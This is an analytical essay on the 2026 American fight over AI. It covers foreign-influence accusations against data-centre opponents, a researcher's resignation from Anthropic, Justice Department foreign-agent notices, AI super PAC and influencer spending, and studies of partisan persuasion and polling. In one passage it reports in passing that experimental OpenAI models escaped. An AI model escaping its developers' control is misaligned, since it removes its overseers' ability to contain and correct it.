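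Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor known from the television programme *Shark Tank*, made the most specific accusation. He is backing Stratos, a data centre in Utah that was planned to cover about twice the area of Manhattan. O'Leary said an "immediate spike in misinformation" followed a local council's approval of the project in early May. He said his team had examined IP addresses and found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese government. He named them as Alliance for a Better Utah, a non-profit, and Elevate Strategies, a consultancy for Democratic candidates.

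Both denied it. Gabi Finlayson of Elevate said that nobody paid the firm to make any content, "let alone any foreign government". Elizabeth Hutchings of Alliance for a Better Utah said O'Leary had claimed there was evidence of millions of dollars coming from the Chinese Communist Party. NPR looked up the group's tax documents, which showed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, much the same as in every year of the past decade. A 2024 return cannot rule out a payment in 2026, but the burden of proof was on O'Leary, who did not answer NPR's questions. An IP address may show roughly where somebody connected to the internet, but not who paid them. The timing is also weak evidence, since neighbours tend to complain when a council approves a very large project.

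Members of Congress took up the theory in June. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked the head of the FBI and two presidential advisers for a briefing on whether the government had evidence of Chinese influence. One of the advisers was David Sacks, a regular host of the podcast on which Baker had aired the theory. Guthrie worded his claim cautiously, saying that entities backed by the Chinese Communist Party "may be attempting" to influence decisions about data centres.

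Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the Justice Department asking for a full investigation. His letter, quoted in *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"* (Klippenstein, 2026), centres on Neville Roy Singham, an American who made his fortune in software and lives in Shanghai. Cotton claimed that a network of left-wing non-profits funded by Singham had spent years producing content against American AI infrastructure and that the Chinese government was the "ultimate paymaster".

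This accusation has more evidence behind it than O'Leary's, though the evidence gets weaker at each step. Singham's funding is well documented. In 2023 the *New York Times* traced hundreds of millions of dollars to groups linked to him, some of which repeated Chinese government talking points. The People's Forum, a New York organisation he funded, had already publicly acknowledged his support. Cotton also claimed that Singham spends the money on Beijing's behalf. Singham has denied taking instructions from any government, and sharing Beijing's views does not prove that he does. The claim about data centres depends on a further link between Singham's groups and the residents who turn up at zoning meetings, and that link has the least support. The fact that left-wing organisations publish articles against data centres does not show that people in rural Utah read them.

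In July the House Ways and Means Committee subpoenaed the People's Forum and two other groups in the network, and a federal grand jury in Manhattan was investigating their funding. Unlike journalists, these investigators can demand bank records, so they may still determine who directs whom.

A covert campaign, probably Chinese, did try to influence the argument. On 10 June OpenAI reported that it had banned a cluster of accounts that had used ChatGPT the previous winter to write posts and make images against data centres. The operators posed as Americans on social media and wrote about energy demand and rising electricity costs. OpenAI thought they worked for a private technology company whose clients included Chinese provincial governments. Their posts attracted little attention. "The debate existed already," said Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations of such operations, and he saw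 no sign that the campaign had succeeded in interfering in it.

OpenAI needs data centres and could conveniently have blamed opposition to them on a foreign plot, so its judgement that the plot achieved little is more credible than the same judgement from an opponent. But OpenAI could see only the operators who used its own product, and others may have used different tools.

The size of the opposition is also hard to reconcile with a small covert campaign. Gallup found that 71% of Americans somewhat or strongly opposed the construction of data centres in their area. Trump has written that the "only reason" for the opposition is that the United States leads every other country in AI, but people have also fought data centres in countries that don't lead in AI. In the Netherlands, Meta gave up a huge data centre project at Zeewolde in 2022 after local and national opposition. By then, grid operators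 around Dublin had practically stopped connecting new data centres.

### September 2026, in order

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Two days later, Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen the posts.

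Some of Coxon's former colleagues agreed with him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's account of the week, quotes him as saying he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Amodei also set out plans to keep building.

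Suspicion of Coxon began almost at once. On 10 September, Bolt (2026) wrote in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, published by the conservative site Townhall, that the story had become "a lot more complicated". On 14 September Trump wrote his posts about a "SICK conspiracy" and about traitors. He also wrote that China was the only one happy about the campaign against AI and data centres, and called people who warn that AI will destroy the world "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that by 16 September David Sacks was suggesting that Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated". Three days later, Trump wrote that the government would be looking for "BAD" and could do so with "our already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System".

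Sacks's suggestion would be more credible if there were evidence of messages between Coxon and a campaign group before 8 September, a payment or a promised job. What is publicly known mostly points the other way. Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). That makes greed an unlikely motive, though people also coordinate for causes that cost them money. Hubinger's reply embarrassed Anthropic, and a company staging a resignation would probably not have its own head of alignment research tell the public that it has no plan. Amodei did make his appeal only four days after Coxon's posts, but an employee's accusation in front of 100 million people would prompt most chief executives to respond.

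Trump's posts name no conspirators, so there is less to check. China may well be happy about opposition to American data centres, but that doesn't show that China caused it.

### The Justice Department's notice

On 16 September, two days after the "Traitors" posts, the Justice Department published a statement about people who act for foreign governments without telling the authorities. Many reports connected the statement to the posts.

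The statement concerns two laws. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal, which may be a government, party, company or private person, to register and disclose it. Section 951 of the federal criminal code punishes people who act for a foreign government without first notifying the attorney general, and prosecutors mostly use it against conduct that resembles spying. The law firm Wiley Rein reproduced a long passage of the statement the same day in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*. In that passage, the department says both duties apply when somebody "acts in the United States as an agent" of a foreign principal or government. It lists the methods it wants to stop, including "covert funding" and "false affiliations", and recognises First Amendment protections.

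Klippenstein, an independent journalist, described the same document very differently. He wrote that the administration had "declared war" on AI's opponents, and that anybody who furthers a foreign power's goals in public must notify the government or risk arrest. The department did mention "public demonstrations" and warn about furthering "the propaganda or other goals" of a foreign power. But Klippenstein acknowledges that it identified no specific protests. He inferred from the timing of Trump's posts, and from letters Guthrie and Cotton had sent in June, that it meant AI's critics. The next day Raw Story's *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison* (2026) put the inference in its headline.

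Other readers thought the department meant somebody else. Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026) reprints the response of the People's Forum, which took the notice as a threat to people protesting against the war on Iran and the blockade of Cuba, and did not mention AI. Jones (2026), in *Trump administration again deploys 'foreign influence' allegations against left critics*, places the notice at the end of a series of such allegations. In February Senator Josh Hawley asked for an investigation into who funded protests against immigration raids. In May Fox News reported that the government was investigating groups with links to Cuba, and published a list of 145 organisations. Jones writes for *People's World*, a socialist paper that grew out of the Communist Party USA, which Trump attacked by name that month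 at the United Nations. Her list still shows that the notice cannot be tied specifically to AI, because the administration was accusing several movements of serving foreign powers and the notice's wording fits any of them.

How the notice applies to a protester depends mainly on the word "agent". Under FARA, an agent is someone who acts at the "order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal, or of an intermediary that a foreign principal largely directs or funds. A farmer who opposes a data centre over its water use is not China's agent, even if China welcomes that opposition. The phrase Jones quotes, "public demonstrations *designed* to further" a foreign power's propaganda, likewise refers to the organisers' intent, not to who agrees with them. Klippenstein's summary omits that condition, as does the People's Forum when it complains that sharing a foreign government's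 position has become grounds for suspicion.

Critics of the law still have reason to worry. A "request" is much looser than an order, and in 1982 a federal appeals court could only place it "somewhere between a command and a plea". ICNL's *Foreign Agents Registration Act*, a guide from a legal centre for non-profits, calls the law overly broad and says that people have repeatedly "weaponized" it against activists. A small residents' group that reads about prison and "public demonstrations" in the same Justice Department statement may stay at home without consulting a lawyer. The department could have reminded lobbyists of their paperwork without mentioning demonstrations. *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?* (Aaron and Hickey, 2026), a discussion on the legal site Just Security, treats the announcement as unusual.

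Convictions are hard to get. Wilful violations carry up to five years in prison, according to the Justice Department, but Zack Smith, a lawyer at the conservative Heritage Foundation, told Fox News that prosecutors must show that the accused knew they were breaking the law, "a very high standard". The government brought only seven criminal cases under the Act between 1966 and 2016, Hickey said in a speech while he was a senior department official. Enforcement picked up after that. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges under both laws to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage", according to Jenner & Block's *Bondi DOJ Pivots on Approach to National Security Enforcement*. But that September Trump signed a memorandum on political violence that listed FARA violations among the crimes to investigate.

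The foreign-agent cases that made news in the following weeks did not involve critics of AI. In October the Justice Department halted its prosecution of a former CIA analyst accused of secretly helping South Korea in return for expensive gifts, according to Law360's *DOJ To Drop Foreign Agent Case Against Ex-CIA Analyst*. In November the department's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026) announced charges against Igor D'iu, whom a grand jury accused of conducting surveillance of a technology and defence company in Silicon Valley. If the charges are true, D'iu is a foreign agent in the ordinary sense.

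Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that AI trade groups spent months lobbying to give companies and federal law enforcement agencies wider powers to exchange information about American citizens, partly by seeking to have the industry designated as critical infrastructure. "Spying on dissenters" is the magazine's description of the purpose. Companies that fear sabotage or hacking could want the same powers for defensible reasons, so the limits on what they may share, and about whom, matter more than the label.

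### Effective altruist money

Trump's officials and allies accuse the effective altruism movement, as well as foreign governments, of secretly funding critics. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement's followers of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, claims that allies of Anthropic back the organisations that warn about AI.

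The most detailed version of this accusation appeared in October in the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student paper that the technology investor Peter Thiel helped found. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" to win support for a government-imposed slowdown. Wang begins with the escape of OpenAI's experimental models, which the company disclosed on 21 July. Two days later, members of Congress introduced bills in response. On 28 July, about 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

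Wang then traces personal and financial ties. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the movement's main online forum since 2015, spoke at one of its conferences in 2016, and was a director at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, donated to a political committee that gets most of its money from Public First, which Anthropic funds. Encode's website lists its financial supporters, including funders close to the movement.

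Most of these links seem to be real, and many come from pages that the groups published themselves, but some prove very little. Wang mentions that Longview received $17.9 million from the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed in 2022 and Bankman-Fried went to prison for fraud, but Hedley did not become a director at Longview until 2024. Wang also writes that two congressmen who introduced bills that July had accepted donations from Anthropic. American companies may not give to candidates directly, so such totals consist of donations from employees and from any political committee the company runs. Those donors may well want to influence AI policy, but the money did not come from Anthropic's own funds.

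The links do not establish the "premeditated" part of the accusation. Nobody has suggested that effective altruists let OpenAI's models out. Organisations that had warned about such an event for years were ready with a letter when it happened, and a week is enough time to write one if the arguments already exist. Campaigners of every kind, from gun control groups to taxpayers' associations, prepare for news that will make people listen. It is fair to call this coordinated, and the letter disclosed the help. A hidden plot would require the signatories to have concealed something, such as payment for signing or a demand that they misstate their views. Wang documents a network of people who know and fund each other, but such a network would look much the same whether they were conspiring or simply agreed.

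The accusation that Anthropic is behind the alarm also fits badly with Coxon's resignation, because he accused Anthropic by name. If its allies organised his resignation, they were paying for an attack on their own company. The theory that alarm is good for business can explain a warning from Amodei and a warning against him equally well, so it is hard to see what evidence would count against it.

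### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents, to ask who was funding critics of its plan to restructure its business away from non-profit control. It sent them as part of a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had brought to stop the restructuring, and in which OpenAI had countersued. NBC News reported in October 2025 that at least seven non-profits had received subpoenas.

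One was Encode, which later helped with *Pacing the Frontier*. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy served him at home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. OpenAI wanted to know about any links to Musk. According to Calvin, it also demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, and documents about SB 53, which Encode was then campaigning for. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

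Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that several organisations, some with no history in the area, had joined the fight against the restructuring after Musk sued. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk. Kwon said this raised questions about who was funding the groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk, and he called subpoenas a normal part of litigation. Those questions were reasonable for some of the recipients, such as the Future of Life Institute, which had received $10 million from Musk in 2015. Encode said that Musk did not fund it, and the founder of the Midas Project, a small watchdog group that was also subpoenaed, joked that he wished Musk did fund his group.

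Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Musk much better than the ones about SB 53. A court case about OpenAI's structure gave the company a reason to ask whether a rival was secretly paying for a campaign, but much less reason to read a non-profit's correspondence about a separate bill that would regulate OpenAI. Some employees were also uneasy. Joshua Achiam, then the company's head of mission alignment, noted publicly that he might be risking his career before writing that "this doesn't seem great".

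A subpoena can settle whether a rumour is true, and a group with nothing to hide may welcome that. But a group with only a few staff has to pay a lawyer to respond, whatever the documents show, and the company that sent the subpoena usually has far more money.

### When the funding claim is true

Even if every accusation about money in these disputes were correct, some of what the critics said would be unaffected. The Chinese accounts that OpenAI banned were writing about rising electricity costs, and Virginia's audit commission had separately predicted higher bills. A foreign government spread that worry for its own reasons, but the reliability of the prediction depends on the commission's method. The same standard applies to O'Leary. His large stake in Stratos may explain why he wanted to believe in Chinese cells, but the reason to doubt his claim is the lack of evidence for it. He would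 have been right if the bank records had shown the money.

Money matters more when the audience cannot check a claim and has to trust the speaker. Coxon says he watched two companies cut corners, and very few people can verify this. It is therefore fair to ask about his motives, and about those of Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic when he agreed with Coxon. Funders can also distort a debate by choosing which true statements to publicise. If wealthy donors support a dozen groups that worry about human extinction and none that worry about water, the public will hear more about extinction. That is a good reason to publish lists of donors and to look for what the well-funded groups leave out.

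Paying people also differs from persuading them. The American foundations that gave C$54.1 million to campaigns against Alberta's oil presumably chose groups that already opposed it, just as R.J. Reynolds looked for smokers who already disliked cigarette taxes. In either case, the donor pays for a view to be expressed more widely, and may get the group to change its priorities. To help determine whether the money also produced the opinion, investigators can check what the group said before receiving it.

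## Who pays for the messages and how they reach people

Investigators needed subpoenas to look into who funds some opponents of data centres. Some of the funding for AI's defenders is easier to trace, because super PACs must disclose their donors to the Federal Election Commission, which oversees American campaign finance.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the biggest of the defenders' political networks, started in August 2025. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a Bellingcat investigation, cites FEC filings showing $125 million from OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Anna Brockman, a16z and its two founders. By April 2026 the network put its total at more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

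Zac Moffatt, a Republican consultant, and Josh Vlasto, a former aide to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, run the Leading the Future network. At its launch they promised to oppose policies that would stifle innovation or let China pull ahead in AI. They also told the *Wall Street Journal* that a "vast force" wanted to slow AI down and "prevent the American worker from benefiting from the US leading in global innovation", according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*. Safety groups had wealthy donors by then, but the super PACs that now oppose Leading the Future did not exist until months later. Moffatt and Vlasto could have argued that a safety rule would harm American workers in some way, which might well be true. By saying "prevent", they accused critics of intending that harm, and so of disloyalty.

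Leading the Future mostly passes its money to other super PACs, which run the ads. By the end of October 2026 it had paid out about $52 million. Think Big, which addresses Democratic voters, and American Mission, which addresses Republicans, each received $20 million. American Mission mainly wants federal rules that would override stricter state ones, according to Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks this spending. In mid-October the network also began running ads through Building the Future, a super PAC that promotes data centres and has spent $2.5 million.

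The network's non-profit, Build American AI, is less transparent because it is a 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" organisation under the tax code, which can run political ads without naming its donors. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described plans for a multimillion-dollar ad campaign in favour of federal rather than state regulation of AI. Leading the Future had given the group $500,000 by the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. The rest of the money must have come from later transfers or other donors, and it is not publicly known whether those donors included AI companies.

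Some of Build American AI's ads asked people to leave their contact details to help the American AI industry "beat China" and "keep AI innovation and jobs here at home". Someone who does so has agreed to a national goal that few Americans oppose, but the group may later count that person as a supporter of its position on state AI laws. R.J. Reynolds recruited smokers in a similar way, using hired meeting rooms.

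Campaign finance reports should also show who receives the money. On 5 May 2026 Campaign Legal Center, a non-profit that wants stricter rules on political money, complained to the FEC that the super PACs Think Big and American Mission were hiding their spending by paying shell companies set up for that purpose (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*). The super PACs deny wrongdoing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept reported in October that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. Even if this is legal, it makes it harder to find out which consultants produced an ad and whether they also work for a candidate, which could be a sign of banned coordination.

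### Public First and Anthropic's money

Public First, a network that says it supports tighter regulation, started a few months after Leading the Future to counter it. Anthropic gave its main organisation, the non-profit Public First Action, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July.

The defenders' network is more open than the other about who pays for its election ads. Donors to Leading the Future give to a super PAC, which must name them. Donors to Public First Action give to a 501(c)(4), which does not have to name them, and the non-profit then pays the super PACs. Koltai found that Public First Action had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans, and $1 million to the bipartisan Public First PAC. A voter who looks up Jobs and Democracy will therefore find Public First Action among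 the donors, but not the people who gave to Public First Action. The public knows about Anthropic's gifts because Anthropic announced them.

Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be used on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge's (2026) analysis for The Intercept. If the condition covers all $40 million, the $24.3 million that Public First Action passed to super PACs came from other donors. But the condition has a limited effect, because using Anthropic's money for staff and issue ads leaves the group more of its other donors' money to spend on elections. Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC, which could spend it directly on election ads.

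Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome. It competes with OpenAI, and a rule binding both companies would help Anthropic if it already meets the requirements. Defenders often make this point, and the best way to test it is to read the rules Anthropic supports. It endorsed SB 53, which binds Anthropic and does little to keep out small competitors, since its heaviest duties fall only on large developers. The law could still suit Anthropic better than it suits a larger, less careful rival.

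Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors ahead of the midterms. The total shows how much a few rich people and companies can spend compared with ordinary donors, but it is a poor measure of how hard the industry is pushing against regulation because it includes donors who want opposite laws. The Brockmans, a16z and its founders gave about three times as much as Anthropic and Amodei. The gap in money for election ads is smaller. Leading the Future gave $40 million to its two main partisan super PACs, while Public First's two received about $28 million from the non-profit and Public First PAC.

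### Ads that leave out AI

Both networks follow a method that cryptocurrency companies used in the 2024 elections through a super PAC called Fairshake. According to Sledge, the companies collected a huge fund, spent it against candidates who favoured rules they disliked, and supported friendly candidates in both parties. The ads can be about anything that moves voters, and other politicians will notice who paid for them and why.

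The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. Bores had written an AI safety bill, the RAISE Act. Moffatt and Vlasto accused him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the whole country's ability to lead on AI jobs and innovation. But Think Big's ads told Democratic voters that he had worked for Palantir, a data company whose software helps the government find and deport immigrants. Bores says he left Palantir because of that work. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, is a donor to Leading the Future, the network behind the ads.

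Bores lost in June. He told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", though a losing candidate would want to believe that.

Koltai's study covers more than 300 online video ad campaigns for and against candidates in the midterms. The ads it reproduces come from Google's Ad Transparency Center, a public archive, and Koltai used FEC filings to trace the money behind them. Leading the Future funded both Think Big and American Mission. Think Big told voters in Utah that they could trust Ben McAdams, a Democrat, because he had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's Make America Great Again movement. In Texas, American Mission called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior".

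Public First's super PACs did the same. In Texas, Defending Our Values supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and Jobs and Democracy supported the Democrat Colin Allred, and their ads seemed to favour or criticise Trump depending on which voters they targeted. None of these four ads mentions AI, and Koltai found that the networks' ads often leave it out. One reason may be that polls show distrust of AI among voters in both parties, so praising a candidate as friendly to AI companies would probably hurt that candidate.

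These ads appeal to identity, but they do not respond to a safety criticism, so they are not identity-based deflections. They may also be accurate, since McAdams may well have fought MAGA and Gober presumably welcomes being called a MAGA warrior. But voters cannot tell from either ad that its sponsor was paying for the opposite message in another state, or that the sponsor's real interest was AI. The candidates have every reason to find out both facts. Koltai counted only online video, so the pattern may differ on television and in leaflets.

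Most of this spending stopped after the primaries. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October and still had $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate money in politics, thinks the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". He may be right, but even a popular industry might have spent most of its money early. Few people vote in primaries, and in a safe seat the primary usually decides who goes to Congress, so a dollar buys more influence at that stage.

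### Paying influencers to talk about China

In April 2026 a marketing agency called SM4 began offering influencers $5,000 a video to talk about AI and China on behalf of Build American AI. The agency approached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who reports on such arrangements, and she described the campaign in *WIRED* in May. According to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, an SM4 employee said the goal was to shift public debate subtly by presenting China's progress in AI as a serious risk to Americans.

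IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes two reported phases of the campaign. In the first, influencers posted their usual material, such as family routines and productivity tips, and praised American AI. In the second, the agency encouraged them to say that Chinese AI could threaten American jobs, data privacy and national security. Build American AI provided sample scripts, one of which ended, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" The newsletter article *The Influence Machine* reports that the agency looked for women who post about family and lifestyle to left-of-centre audiences.

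Some of the influencers' posts were labeled as advertisements, but the labels did not always make clear who had paid. Viewers would have needed a name to learn that the message came from a group tied to AI investors, who profit if Americans worry about Chinese AI and want their own companies to move faster. Even with the name "Build American AI", they would have had to look the group up, and they would not have found a full list of its donors.

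The warnings may be sound. People have good reasons to be careful about what they type into an app that is accountable to the Chinese government, and many say so without being paid. But a script that ends with "Team USA" encourages viewers to take a side without giving them a safety rule to think about. Most people also wouldn't expect to have to check the claims of someone they follow for recipes or parenting advice.

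The news site Acutus made it even harder for readers to know whose opinions they were getting. Model Republic, an investigative publication, found that the Acutus journalist Michael Chen did not exist and that many of the site's quotations appeared to come from older web pages. More than a third of its articles read like paid advocacy for pharmaceutical, cryptocurrency, natural gas and data centre interests. The site criticised states that regulate AI, and after an attack on Sam Altman's home it accused safety advocates of "anti-technology extremism". These details come from PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, was one of the groups Acutus condemned, and it says the site appears to be linked to OpenAI. The fake journalist is good evidence that somebody wanted to hide who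 was writing, but the site favoured so many industries that it would take a payment record or something similar to show who commissioned a particular article.

### The September posts and the tracking links

Model Republic also published Tyler Johnston's analysis of the posts that attacked safety advocates in September 2026. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, which Johnston founded. OpenAI had subpoenaed the group, so he had been involved in the dispute for some time.

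Johnston plotted how often the accounts he selected used each of the nine lines of attack he identified, day by day. All nine had been around for a long time, and each spiked immediately after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Johnston names the White House, a16z, Leading the Future, the *All-In* podcast and two advocacy groups, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future, among those that pushed the attacks.

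The spike would look much the same with or without a coordinated campaign. Coxon's posts had 173 million views by the time Johnston wrote, and Amodei published his essay on pacing AI in the same week, so people who disliked AI regulation had plenty to respond to at the same time without being told to. Evidence of coordination would be messages between the accounts, payments, or distinctive wording that appeared in many places within minutes. Much of the activity was also open. Leading the Future exists to oppose people like Coxon, and posts from its own account don't mislead readers about that.

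Johnston's categories also mix accusations with arguments. Calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" attacks a group of people. But he also counts the argument that existing liability laws can serve in place of new regulation. Some legal scholars hold this serious policy position, and lawmakers should hear it whoever posts it. Another of the nine lines is criticism of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Depending on the post, that might be a smear or a fair question about METR's methods.

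In November, Model Republic published better evidence of payment in Philip Dowdell's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, which concerns Urban Legend, a marketing firm that works with right-wing influencers. Dowdell followed the shortened links in their posts. The links usually sent readers through mycreator.studio, a tracking address with a code for the influencer and the campaign, before opening the promoted article. Many then reached the article with a tag that named Urban Legend as the source of the visit. Under its 2023 terms, the firm pays creators for "conversions", such as a click, a sign-up or a donation. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred of these links also advertised the firm with the words "Wanna be a paid influencer?"

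Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts with such links, most of them unrelated to AI. At least two dozen campaigns were about AI, and they involved over 80 influencers on X across more than a year. Most of their posts did not mention payment. The most common claims were that Anthropic and OpenAI are "woke" and that the administration is right about China and chips. Other campaigns attacked "AI doomers". Only three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI.

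Publishers seem to have taken money too. Trending Politics, a news site, filed four of its five promoted articles as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Upward News, which sells advertisements in the form of articles, ran an unsigned piece praising the sale of Nvidia chips to China. Urban Legend created its first link to the piece within two and a half hours of publication.

The tracking links are strong evidence that Urban Legend ran these campaigns, but they do not identify its clients. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI. Dowdell connects other campaigns to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to David Sacks, partly because those campaigns promoted articles by the group's senior policy adviser. Several campaigns helped Nvidia, but that is not enough to show that Nvidia paid for them. Urban Legend declined to comment.

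Several clients with different aims probably paid for these posts. Build American AI would be unlikely to pay for attacks on OpenAI, whose president funds Build American AI's parent network, and Urban Legend takes on clients who disagree with one another. The messages about China also conflicted. In 2026 some influencers could earn $5,000 for a video warning that Chinese AI threatened American families, while others promoted an article that described selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China as a way "to ensure American AI dominance".

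## Whether the framing changes opinions, votes and laws

Sponsors who pay influencers $5,000 a video presumably expect the message to work, but their expectations are poor evidence that it does. Psychologists have a theory of why such messages might work, but experiments testing it have had mixed results.

### Identity-protective cognition

Identity-protective cognition is a tendency to accept or reject evidence according to whether it threatens one's standing in a group. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, developed the idea with colleagues in the 2000s to explain why Americans disagree so sharply about risks such as guns and climate change. A coal miner's opinion about global warming has no measurable effect on the climate, but he may lose friends at work over it, so he has a personal reason to doubt the evidence, whether or not he notices himself doing it. If the theory is right, a defender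 who persuades people that a safety criticism attacks their group also gives them a reason to resist the evidence for it.

In a 2003 study, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed American students a welfare proposal and told some of them which party supported it. Liberal students backed a strict programme if they thought Democrats did, and conservative students backed a generous one if they thought Republicans did. Most believed they had judged the proposal on its details. A few years later, Kahan's team asked about 1,850 Americans about nanotechnology, which few of them knew much about. People with different cultural outlooks held similar views until they read a short, balanced account of the risks and benefits, after which their views diverged. This suggests that information alone may not settle a dispute about a new technology.

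Kahan's best-known experiment has held up less well. In 2013 his team showed 1,111 adults a small table of results on either whether a skin cream helped with rashes or whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns cut crime. People who were good with numbers read the skin cream table more accurately. On guns, they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate partisans disagreed most. Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, and Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand tested the idea on a large representative American sample in 2023. Neither team found good evidence that skill with numbers makes political bias worse. The bias appears more reliably, but its cause is disputed. Someone who rejects a surprising result may be protecting his standing, or he may just trust what he already knew more than a single table.

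Tappin, Adam Berinsky and Rand also tested whether loyalty to a leader blocks persuasion. They gave about 4,500 Americans arguments on 24 policy issues and told some of them that Donald Trump or Joe Biden took the opposite view. The leaders' views moved their own supporters, often more than the arguments did. But the arguments persuaded people about as much when their leader disagreed as when nobody mentioned him. If the same holds for AI, Trump's dismissal of a safety warning would make his supporters less likely to accept the warning, but it would not make them ignore the evidence. The experiment did not test stronger messages, though, such as calling the critics traitors.

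### Safety against China in the polls

Most tests of the race argument are polls that ask people to choose between safety and the lead over China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a survey of 2,702 registered voters, conducted from 3 to 7 April 2026 by Change Research, a polling firm that works mostly for Democratic and progressive clients. A majority preferred stricter rules even if that might cede the lead to China. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. A year earlier, the firm had found majorities both for stricter rules at home and for slowing China's progress. So most voters ranked staying ahead of China below safety, but did not reject it as a goal.

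Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 thought it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, 34% thought it was somewhat important, and 22% thought it mattered little or not at all. The share who considered it extremely or very important was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats. Three times as many people thought China was ahead as thought the United States was, which makes many Americans ready to believe a warning about losing. But Pew did not ask them to give anything up for the lead, and people readily call a goal important when they don't have to sacrifice anything for it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* notes that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's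 stores after its release in January 2025.

Polls that ask voters to weigh AI safety against competition with China get very different results depending on the wording. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of registered voters from December 2025, in which eight in ten favoured a careful approach to manage the risks and two in ten preferred to move rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. The result was much closer three months later in Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026), which asked which was the bigger risk. Letting companies develop AI with limited regulation was chosen by 43%, and strict regulations that might let a country like China take the lead by 33%, while 23% were not sure. Opinion probably did not change that much in three months. Fox described the safety option as "careful", which few people oppose,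 while Napolitan described it as "strict" and let people answer that they were not sure.

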